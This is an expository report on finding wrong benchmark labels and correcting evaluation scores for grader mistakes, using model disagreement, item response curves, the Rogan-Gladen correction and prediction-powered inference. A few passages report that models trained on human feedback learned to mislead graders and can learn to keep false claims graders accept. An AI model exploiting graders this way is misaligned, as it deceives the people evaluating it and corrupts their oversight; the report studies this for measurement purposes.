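A record like this lets the next person challenge the reasoning without starting again. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) kept a similar record for a dataset of word meanings in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. Three language specialists independently reviewed suspicious labels, and a fixed two-out-of-three rule decided each case. The team changed 211 labels, removed 56 items that had no good answer, and published every reviewer's choice and reason. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) divides the work further. One AI agent gathers evidence about a possible fault in a test, a second judges the evidence, and a third checks that judgment before the test's maintainers decide what to change.

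#### When to leave a claim unresolved

Another SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset labels it true because of a study that found no increase. DeepFact-Eval called it false and cited newer research with longer follow-up, which found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

Both sides have evidence, but it concerns different outcomes. The newer research includes conditions such as high blood pressure, which most people wouldn't call a serious event, so it doesn't refute the claim. It does make the older study less reassuring about long-term use. Unless the adjudicator can find a long-term study of heart attacks and strokes, they should mark the claim "unresolved" and note that such a study would reopen the case.

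When graders disagree because a claim is unclear, the adjudicator should reword it before labeling it. For example, one dataset includes the claim that Lawson was established in 1975. That is true of the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939, so the reworded claim should name the company.

Unresolved claims are common enough to affect scores. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of those cases, the abstract didn't support SciFact's label. Experts reviewed the other 17. They decided 10, siding with DeepFact-Eval on 4, and weren't confident enough to decide the remaining 7. Huang and colleagues assumed that the undecided claims would split in the same proportion and estimated DeepFact-Eval's accuracy at 94.7%. Depending on the correct verdicts for those seven claims, its accuracy could be anywhere from 93.1%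 to 96.8%. Publishing that range would be more honest than forcing a verdict on each claim.

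## Finding wrong labels by looking at where models disagree with them

Re-checking every label in a large dataset is slow, so researchers often have AI models answer every question or judge every claim, and people re-check the labels that differ from the models' answers. In one recent test, 12 leading models all gave the same answer to 69 MMLU questions, and the answer key gave a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could settle, but requiring all 12 models to agree found only 40% of the errors experts already knew about. Looser rules can find more errors but waste more of the re-checkers' time. None of these rules finds errors that the models share, so people should also re-check a random sample of labels that match the models' answers.

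A screen that flags labels models disagree with can be judged by its yield, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its coverage, the share of all wrong labels that it flags. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a screen flags 400 labels, of which 300 are wrong. The yield is 75% and the coverage is 60%. Flagging labels at random would give a yield of about 5%. Coverage is much harder to measure than yield, because someone has to estimate how many errors the screen didn't flag.

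### When every model gives the same other answer

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released their test of MMLU as a preprint on 1 December 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

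Of the 69 cases, 63 have been settled, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was correct in 61. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the second, experts chose a third option, so copying the models' answer into the key would have replaced one wrong answer with another in both cases. Even if the key is right in all six unsettled cases, it was wrong in 91% of the 69.

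The yield is so high partly because the questions have four options. If 12 models guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would all pick the same one less than once in 100,000 tries. The same rule would probably have a lower yield on true-or-false claims, because any two models that reject "true" automatically agree on "false".

The 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 keys that experts working on MMLU-Redux had already corrected. One reason is that a single model can prevent a flag by accepting the key. If each model had a 93% chance of rejecting a wrong key, independently of the others, all 12 would reject it only 42% of the time, but at least ten would do so 95% of the time. Requiring only ten rejections would gain less than that in practice, because models make many of the same mistakes, and it would also flag more correct keys. Memorisation may have prevented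 some flags too. Gema and colleagues suspected that models had learned some of MMLU's wrong answers, and a model that has learned a wrong answer won't reject it.

The experts may have missed errors too. They had already found only 34 of the 63 errors that the models pointed to, or 54%. If they had reviewed all 5,406 questions and found the other errors at the same rate, their 85 corrections would imply about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are obvious to both people and models, which makes the two searches overlap more than they would by chance.

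### Using the models' confidence

Screening for wrong labels can also use the models' confidence. Nahum and colleagues took the probabilities each model gave to "consistent" and "inconsistent" and averaged each one across models and prompts. They used the answer with the higher average as the verdict and that average as the confidence.

One source passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be judged reads, "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts who re-checked the label also judged it consistent.

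About 46% of all the labels the models disputed were wrong. Among those they contradicted with more than 95% confidence, more than two-thirds were wrong. Such confident models can still be mistaken in up to a third of these cases because most labels are correct, so even a low error rate leads them to reject many correct labels. Suppose the models are right about 95% of claims, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The models then correctly reject 9.5% of the labels and wrongly reject 4.5%, so 68% of the rejected labels are wrong. If only 3% of the labels are wrong, that share falls to 37% with the same models.

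The yield from one dataset therefore predicts the yield from another poorly. The yield should also fall each time people correct the labels and run the screen again, unless the models have improved.

Some companies don't let users see these probabilities, so Nahum and colleagues suggest asking the same model repeatedly and using the share of answers that agree, as the AI judge in the DeepMind study did. They also found that averaging over more models and prompts improved error detection. We don't know what share of the wrong labels their method caught, because the experts re-checked only the labels the models disputed.

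### Curves that fall as models get stronger

If a question is merely difficult, strong models should answer it correctly more often than weak ones. If the label is wrong, the pattern can reverse, because strong models avoid the wrong answer while weak ones sometimes stumble into it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a score. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, then used a formula that psychologists developed for exams:

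$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that model $m$ gives the reference answer to item $i$. The model's ability is $\theta_m$, the item's difficulty is $b_i$, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The floor $c_i$ is how often a very weak model gives the reference answer, and the ceiling $d_i$ is how often an extremely strong one does.

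The curve rises with ability if the ceiling is 1, but falls towards zero if the ceiling is 0, because the formula then becomes $c_i(1-\sigma)$. The table shows both curves for an invented item with four options ($a_i = 2$, $b_i = 0$, $c_i = 0.25$).

| Model's ability | Matches the label if the ceiling is 1 | Matches the label if the ceiling is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (−1) | 34% | 22% |
| Average (0) | 63% | 13% |
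| Strong (+1) | 91% | 3% |

Land and Bikel fitted both curves to the models' results on every real item. They measured each curve's fit by its average log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve gives more probability to the models' actual results. An item's score is the falling curve's fit minus the rising curve's. A positive score means the falling curve fits better, so the label is suspect.

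One of their plots shows why they fixed the ceiling at 0 or 1. It plots each model's ability against whether the model matched the label on an item from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Strong models matched the label less often than weak ones. When the researchers let the software fit any ceiling, it returned 0.73, which makes the item look only mildly suspicious. That solution was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Allowing only 0 or 1 clearly favoured the falling curve, and the label was wrong.

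Some flagged labels need no expertise to check. One question asks how many apples Marin and his neighbor Nancy eat in 30 days if they each eat 4 a day. The reference answer is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

#### How well the curves work

The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer. The same was true of 3% of the unflagged items, which implies that the method caught a little over half of all such items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label, not counting items with no single best answer.

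Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label was much simpler and came close, with a yield of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting disagreements across all 114 models had a yield of only 73.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using only the strongest models, which a team can do without fitting any curves.

The curves also need many models. The yield among the top 100 items was 98% with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting rejections did slightly better, at 75%.

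These yields depend on an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read the reasoning of up to three models on each side and decided whether the label was wrong. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel of 114 models. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but as the judge it could still share mistakes with the remaining models. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that the judge caught many bad labels but sometimes upheld a label when both answers were acceptable.

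The results also provide little evidence about factual claims. Only 32 of the 874 flags came from the three multiple-choice tests of science and maths. The rest came from benchmarks for picking the better answer, where a "wrong" label often ranks a one-sentence reply above a full one.

When a question has a tempting wrong answer, weak models guess and strong ones converge on the same mistake. Such questions need separate treatment, because they can't be distinguished from questions with wrong labels by the models' answers alone. Land and Bikel suspect that tempting wrong answers explain why 6 of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond were flagged. They assumed the answer keys for those questions were right, because two experts had independently answered each question correctly.

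Curves also can't help with an item where every model's answer is marked wrong, because strong and weak models don't differ on it. The researchers removed 27 such items before fitting the curves and inspected them by hand. They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other 5 a matter of taste, so a team that uses curves should still check these items separately.

### Screens with lower yields

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. One flagged question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key lists 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

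The rule flagged 1,140 questions, and GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them against official sources such as vulnerability databases. It judged that the models were right and the key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%), that both were wrong in 16, and that the key was right in 653. The other 91 remained uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and agreed with 46, which is reassuring, although GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags.

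The low threshold probably explains part of the low yield. Only 84 of the 1,140 flags were unanimous, and four of the ten models were small (20 billion parameters or fewer). The subject may matter too, since about 70% of the flags came from one benchmark, AthenaBench, whose tasks include working out a severity rating from a short description of a software flaw. Models can easily make the same mistake on a task like that.

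#### An audit with a control group

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) reported an audit of both disputed and undisputed medical exam questions. Twelve models had answered 3,076 questions. The audit covered all 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from the 1,448 that every model answered correctly.

The researchers shuffled the questions and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, without saying which group each came from or what the other models had answered. Claude answered each question before judging the answer key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every flag, and the researchers kept only the flags that held up after this review.

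| Group | Questions | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally good | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 19 | 46 | 65 (61%) |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 54 | 60 (13%) |
| Answered correctly by all 12 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI auditor was asked to look for bad keys, but the control group shows that it did not find fault with everything. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Among the questions that every model missed, the auditor found some fault in 61%, but it judged the key plainly wrong or out of date in only 18%. No clinician reviewed the flags, so these figures are provisional.

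#### A second panel to sort the flags

Another way to raise the yield is to have other models judge the flagged items independently. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a test with yes-or-no questions about images. People checked 100 apparent failures by one small model and found 45 real mistakes, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. A panel of AI judges then answered the same questions without seeing the label or the first model's answer.

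The panel rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels and about 15 of the 45 correct ones. Based on the published percentages, it rejected 65 labels in total. Reviewing only the labels the panel rejected therefore raises the share that are wrong from 37% to about 55%, while missing only one of the 37. This is worthwhile if human time is scarce, but it can't recover wrong labels that the first model had accepted.

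### The screens compared

| Study and rule | Yield | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance: all 12 models give the same other answer | 63 of 63 settled cases | 40% of known errors |
| Nahum and colleagues: over 95% confidence | More than two-thirds | Unknown |
| Land and Bikel: falling curve fits better | 81%, including items with no single best answer | A little over half, according to an AI judge |
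| Berriche and colleagues: at least half of the models share another answer | 24% | Unknown |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal: all 12 models miss the question | 18% plainly wrong or outdated, 61% with any fault | Unknown |

The rules were tested on datasets with different shares of wrong labels, so the table isn't a fair comparison of them. A sensible approach is to rank the labels by how many strong models disagree with them, then have people work down the list until they find too few wrong labels to justify the time.

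### Why re-checking only disputed labels inflates scores

A wrong label lowers a model's score when the model is right and raises it when the model makes the same mistake. People who re-check only the labels that differ from the model's answers can find the first kind of error but never the second.

Suppose a model and a set of human labels are each right on 900 of 1,000 true-or-false claims, and both are wrong on the same 40.

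| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 840 | 60 |
| Model is wrong | 60 | 40 |

The model's true accuracy is 90%, but it matches the label on 880 of the 1,000 claims, so it scores 88%. Someone then re-checks the 120 disputed labels and corrects the 60 that are wrong, which raises the score to 94%. Although the labels are now more accurate, the score is off by 4 points instead of 2, because the model gave the same wrong answer as the label on the 40 claims that are still mislabelled.

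The same effect probably explains part of the rise in language models' scores after Nahum and colleagues corrected their datasets. Experts confirmed each correction, so some of the improvement is surely real, but how much is unknown.

Removing faulty questions can have a similar effect. When Nananukul and Kejriwal dropped all 125 flagged questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. Removing any 65 questions that every model had missed would raise a score of 88% by about two points, whether or not the answer keys were wrong. Dropping the 125 questions changed the ranking only by separating two tied models by 0.3 points.

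#### Checking a sample of the labels nobody disputes

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the undisputed labels as well. In the example above, re-checking 200 of the 880 undisputed labels would find about 9 errors, which implies about 40 among all 880. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 21 to 73, but it is enough to show that the 94% is too high. It also puts the screen's coverage at about 60%, since the disputed labels contained 60 of an estimated 100 errors.

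The sample of undisputed labels has to be fairly large because errors among them are usually rare. The medical audit found none in its control group of 60, but this is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, or roughly 86 of the 1,448 questions on which every model matched the answer key. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking about 370 labels and finding no errors.

### When the models share a mistake

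Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can all make the same mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents reviewed 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws, and decided whether each warning was real. All four disagreed with the label on 574 warnings. If their mistakes had been independent, that would have happened about 120 times.

When all four agents disagree with a label, the label may be wrong or the agents may share a mistake. About half of the 574 such cases came from a single code repository, which suggests a problem with how it was labelled. Even without that repository, all four agents disagreed with the label on 309 warnings, when about 65 would be expected. When disagreements cluster in one source, it helps to check a few of those first, since one faulty rule may explain hundreds of labels.

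Models can also all be wrong because they lack information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 missed the same five. Some of the hardest questions depended on a legal text missing from the prompt, or on a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned. In such cases, the answer key can be right even if every model disagrees with it. People who screen claims about recent events should therefore give the models a search tool, or expect them to flag many correct labels.

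Agreement among answers is even weaker evidence that they are right when they all come from one model. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question, all produced with the same underlying model. When all eight agreed, their answer still differed from the answer key 13% to 22% of the time. The key may be wrong in some of those cases, but probably not in most.

The same study showed the model evidence against its unanimous answers. The model then changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. A team could use this to sort its flags, by showing the models the best evidence for each existing label and moving a flag down the list if they change their answers. But the model in the study kept most of its wrong answers even after seeing the evidence, so a model keeping its answer doesn't show that the label is wrong.

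Because models can share mistakes, a person should check the undisputed labels against original sources. In the medical audit, an AI checked the control group, so the clean result shows only that one more AI accepted the same 60 answers. The person shouldn't see the models' answers first, because graders in the DeepMind study often followed an AI's verdict even when it was wrong.

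## Correcting truthfulness scores for grader mistakes

Graders' mistakes change a model's score predictably, so the true error rate can be calculated from the reported one if we know the graders' detection rate (the share of false claims they catch) and false-alarm rate (the share of true claims they mark false). For an accurate model, though, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and overestimating that rate by 2.5 percentage points can turn a 3% error rate into a negative one. Having careful people re-grade a random sample of the claims is often more reliable, and it is also safer when the original graders treat two models differently.

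### How grader mistakes change a score

Graders label a claim false either because it is false and they caught it, or because it is true and they raised a false alarm. If $e$ is the true share of false claims, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the reported error rate $r$ is on average

$$r = De + F(1-e)$$

Suppose graders catch 80% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of true ones. They grade 1,000 claims from each of two models.

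| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 100 |
| False claims caught | 24 | 80 |
| True claims wrongly flagged, on average | 48.5 | 45 |
| Reported error rate | 7.25% | 12.5% |
| Share of flagged claims that are true | 67% | 36% |

Model A's reported error rate is more than twice its real one, and two-thirds of its claims that graders marked false are true. The real gap between the models' error rates is 7 points, but the reported gap is 5.25. Grading mistakes multiply every such gap by $D - F$, which statisticians call Youden's index and which is 0.75 here.

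The distortion grows as models improve, because there are fewer false claims to catch and more true ones to flag by mistake.

| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 3% | 7.25% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

With these graders, the expected reported error rate is at least 5%, however accurate the model is. If Model A's developers halved its errors to 1.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 7.25% to about 6.1%, which looks like a minor improvement. A wrong answer key also acts like a false alarm, which is partly why scores rose when Zhai and colleagues repaired Humanity's Last Exam.

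At a true error rate of 20%, misses and false alarms cancel out. Above that rate, the graders make a model look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI judge's mistakes also cancel out at a particular level of accuracy. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of models that are less than 75% accurate and understates the accuracy of better ones.

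### Working back to the true error rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true error rate:

$$e = \frac{r-F}{D-F}$$

For Model A this is (7.25% − 5%) / 0.75, or 3%, and for Model B it is (12.5% − 5%) / 0.75, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works for both human and automated graders, as long as $D$ and $F$ differ. If graders flag true and false claims equally often, their labels contain no information about the error rate.

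Nobody knows $D$ and $F$ exactly, so the next table shows how Model A's corrected error rate changes if these figures are slightly wrong.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 4% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 7.5% | −0.3% |

Model A makes so few false claims that a ten-point error in the detection rate barely changes its corrected score. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate changes the score by about 1.3 points, because it affects the 97% of its claims that are true.

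An error rate can't be negative. Graders with a 7.5% false-alarm rate should flag at least 7.5% of any model's claims on average, so if they flag only 7.25%, either the assumed rate is too high or chance lowered the count. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) add in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the graders' error rates may not carry over from the material used to measure them. Publishing a negative corrected rate as "0% errors" would hide the problem.

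A wrong assumption about the false-alarm rate affects the gap between two models less than it affects each model's score. If the rate is really 5% but the researchers assume 7.5%, the corrected gap between the two models is 7.2 points, almost the right answer, because the same mistake shifts both scores. The correction widens the gap and its margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't make a doubtful gap more convincing.

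### How much wider the interval gets

With estimated error rates, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{(D-F)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{(1-e)^2F(1-F)}{m_T} + \frac{e^2D(1-D)}{m_F}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of graded claims, and $m_T$ and $m_F$ are the numbers of true and false check items. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the others come from uncertainty about the graders. For Model A, with 1,000 graded claims:

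| What the researchers know about the graders | 95% interval for Model A's error rate |
|---|---|
| The exact error rates | 0.9% to 5.1% |
| Results on 1,000 true and 100 false check items | 0.2% to 5.8% |
| Results on 173 true and 27 false check items | 0% to 7.8% |
| Results on 100 true and 100 false check items | 0% to 8.9% |

The last two rows use 200 check items each. An equal split is a good default for studying graders, but if the main goal is to correct an accurate model's score, more of the items should be true. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind, then dividing the rest according to how often the grader errs on each. Their rule gives the split of 173 and 27 used here.

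A corrected rate can be very uncertain when the test's own error rate was measured on few people. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

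A large survey can't make up for uncertainty about a test's error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, looked at a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive. If the test never gave a false positive, the corrected rate was about 6%. But the published uncertainty allowed a false-positive rate of up to 3.5%, which would lower the corrected rate to about 2%. An interval that treats the test's error rates as exact leaves out this uncertainty and is far too narrow.

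Software may treat the graders' error rates as known. Three of the four interval methods in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* do this. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for uncertainty in the rates but is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adjusts for small samples. Another option is to bootstrap, redrawing both the graded claims and the check items at random many times and recalculating the score each time.

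### Combining many cheap labels with a few careful ones

A project can measure directly how far the graders' labels shift the score, without estimating their error rates. Careful people re-grade a random sample of the claims, and the project corrects the score by the difference between their verdicts and the original labels. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements. In fact-checking, the original labels can come from ordinary graders or an AI judge.

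Suppose graders label 4,000 of Model A's claims and flag 290 (7.25%) as false. Specialists re-grade a random 200 and find that 6 (3%) are false. The graders had caught 5 of those 6 but also flagged 10 true claims, for a total of 15 (7.5%). They therefore overstated the error rate in the sample by 4.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from 7.25% gives a corrected error rate of 2.75%.

Here the basic method is less precise than using the specialists' verdicts alone. Those verdicts give an estimate of 3%, plus or minus about 2.4 points, while the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.1 points. The graders made so many mistakes that giving their labels full weight added more noise than information.

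A refined version called PPI++ gives the cheap labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{e} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

The first term is the error rate that the specialists found. The bracket is the graders' error rate on all claims minus their rate on the sample, which shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually many claims that graders flag. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels. The best weight here is about a third, which gives 2.9% with a margin of about 2.1 points. (With only 6 false claims in the sample, all these margins are rough.)

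Poor predictions can make the basic version of prediction-powered inference less precise, as they do here. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as merely failing to improve precision, which is true with a well-chosen weight.

The saving is modest, since the 4,000 cheap labels are worth about 60 additional careful labels. If the graders caught 95% of false claims and flagged only 1% of true ones, they would be worth about 400. A project with mediocre graders and an accurate model may therefore do better to spend the money on careful grading.

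*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic method is more precise in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same random sample. Lee and colleagues compared that correction with spending the same budget on human grading alone. If an AI judge is right on 90% of both correct and incorrect answers, the corrected score is more precise than human grading only for models between about 17% and 83% accurate. For a model that is 97% accurate, the judge would have to be right about 97% of the time. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

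#### Why the sample has to be random

Prediction-powered inference doesn't work with ordinary hidden check items, because they contain a different share of false claims than the model's answers do. If half the check items are false, Model A's graders will flag 42.5% of them, which is 7.5 points too few. Adding 7.5 points to Model A's reported score would give an error rate of 14.75%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 3%, since it uses the graders' error rates on true and false claims separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and because a project can reuse those rates for the next model without repeating the careful grading.

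Re-grading only suspicious or disputed claims causes a similar problem. Most versions of the method assume that earlier labels don't influence which items people check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for model rankings, but a team without a statistician should choose which claims to re-grade at random.

### When graders treat two models differently

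Reusing graders' error rates across models is safe only if graders are equally accurate on every model, and differences in writing style can affect their accuracy. Suppose Model B's answers sound so confident that graders catch only 40% of its false claims and flag only 2% of its true ones. Its reported rate of false claims is then 5.8%, lower than Model A's 7.25%. Correcting both scores with the graders' error rates on Model A gives 3% for A and 1.1% for B, although B's real rate is 10%. The correction leaves the models in the wrong order and widens the gap between them from 1.45 to 1.9 percentage points.

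Confident wording seems to have had a similar effect on the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Training a model can also change how well people grade it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before it was trained on human-style feedback and 65% afterwards.

Differences in subject matter can cause the same problem. Suppose graders wrongly flag 2% of true claims about sport and 12% of those about medicine. If the check items are split evenly between the two, the average false-alarm rate is 7%. For a model that makes 80% of its claims about sport and the rest about medicine, the rate is 4%. If 3% of its claims are false and graders detect the usual 80% of those, correcting with the 7% average gives an error rate of about −1%. Correcting each subject's score separately and then combining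 the results would avoid this, if there are enough check items in each subject.

#### Two tests with AI judges

The best recent evidence on how badly shared error rates can mislead comes from AI judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden's index of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

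| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates across models nearly tripled the wrong model's apparent lead. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

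Comparing a judge's error rates on the two models before applying a shared correction is sensible but may not be enough. In mathematics, the difference in the judge's Youden's index between the models was small enough to be due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested another shortcut, measuring a judge's error rates on one version of a model and reusing them for the next. The models were coding agents, so running tests could show whether their work succeeded. Reusing the old rates raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Dividing by Youden's index enlarges any false difference the judge created, along with noise in the estimated rates. In a separate test with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point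 gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

When two models have similar scores, the safest design is to re-grade a random sample of each model's answers, using the same questions for both. The cheap labels may then add little. Li found that adding an AI judge's labels to 80 carefully labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### What an evaluation report should state about its graders

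Many published evaluations report too little for readers to attempt any of these corrections. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers in which people judged AI-written text. Only 46% reported how often the graders agreed, about 30% said how they settled disagreements, and 9% gave any statistical measure such as a margin of error. None had calculated in advance how many items they needed.

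*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract similar details about 2,667 labelling tasks. Papers reported the graders' recruitment for 90% of the tasks but their training for only 19%. They gave less detail when the labels were used to evaluate a model than when they went into a new dataset. Readers can't tell whether an unreported step took place.

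Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting, among other things, who the graders were, how they were trained and how their work was checked. Fiedler's checklist for AI judges adds the judges' error rates for each model, with intervals. A factuality evaluation needs to report both. The invented entries below continue the example of Model A's 4,000 claims.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
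| Standard and date | True or false on evidence available on 1 December 2026 |
| Undecided claims | Another 160 claims marked "could not determine", not included in the score |
| Graders | 12 freelancers with two hours' training, one per claim, instructions published |
| How their accuracy was measured | Two specialists re-graded a random 200 claims without seeing the first labels and settled their disagreements by discussion |
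| False alarms | 10 of 194 true claims, or 5% (95% interval 3% to 9%) |
| Misses | 1 of 6 false claims, or 17% (95% interval 3% to 56%) |
| Raw error rate | 7.25% |
| Corrected error rate | 2.9% (95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%), using PPI++ |
| What the interval covers | Chance in the choice of claims and of the re-graded sample, but not mistakes by the specialists |

A report that compares models should give the two grader error rates for each model separately, along with the counts behind them, so that readers can redo the correction with their own assumptions. A project that can't do any re-grading should still publish the raw score with a few corrected values for plausible error rates. For Model A, a false-alarm rate of 4% would lower the raw score of 7.25% to 4.3%, and a rate of 6% would lower it to 1.7%. Readers would then at least know not to rely on the raw score alone.

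## What grader mistakes do to reward models and the systems trained on them

Random grading mistakes weaken a reward model's preferences but usually don't reverse them, and more labels help. Systematic mistakes do more harm, because a model can learn to leave out true claims that graders tend to reject and to keep false ones that they tend to accept. In experiments from 2026 on mathematics, science and programming, many models learned almost as well when up to 30% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy fell further at higher rates. Those experiments used tasks that software can check, so they are weak evidence about factual claims in ordinary prose.

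### Random flips shrink a preference but don't reverse it

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is an answer's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 2.2 means a 90% chance for the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss $-\log\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the grader chose and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores much higher.

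Suppose one answer is accurate, the other contains a mistake, and careful graders would prefer the accurate one 90% of the time. If graders also click the wrong button 20% of the time, the accurate answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a true preference $p$ into

$$\tilde{p} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

The distance from 50% is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which here reduces it from 40 points to 24, but the better answer stays ahead as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%.

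| True preference for the better answer | Its lead in score | Preference after 20% flips | Its lead after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
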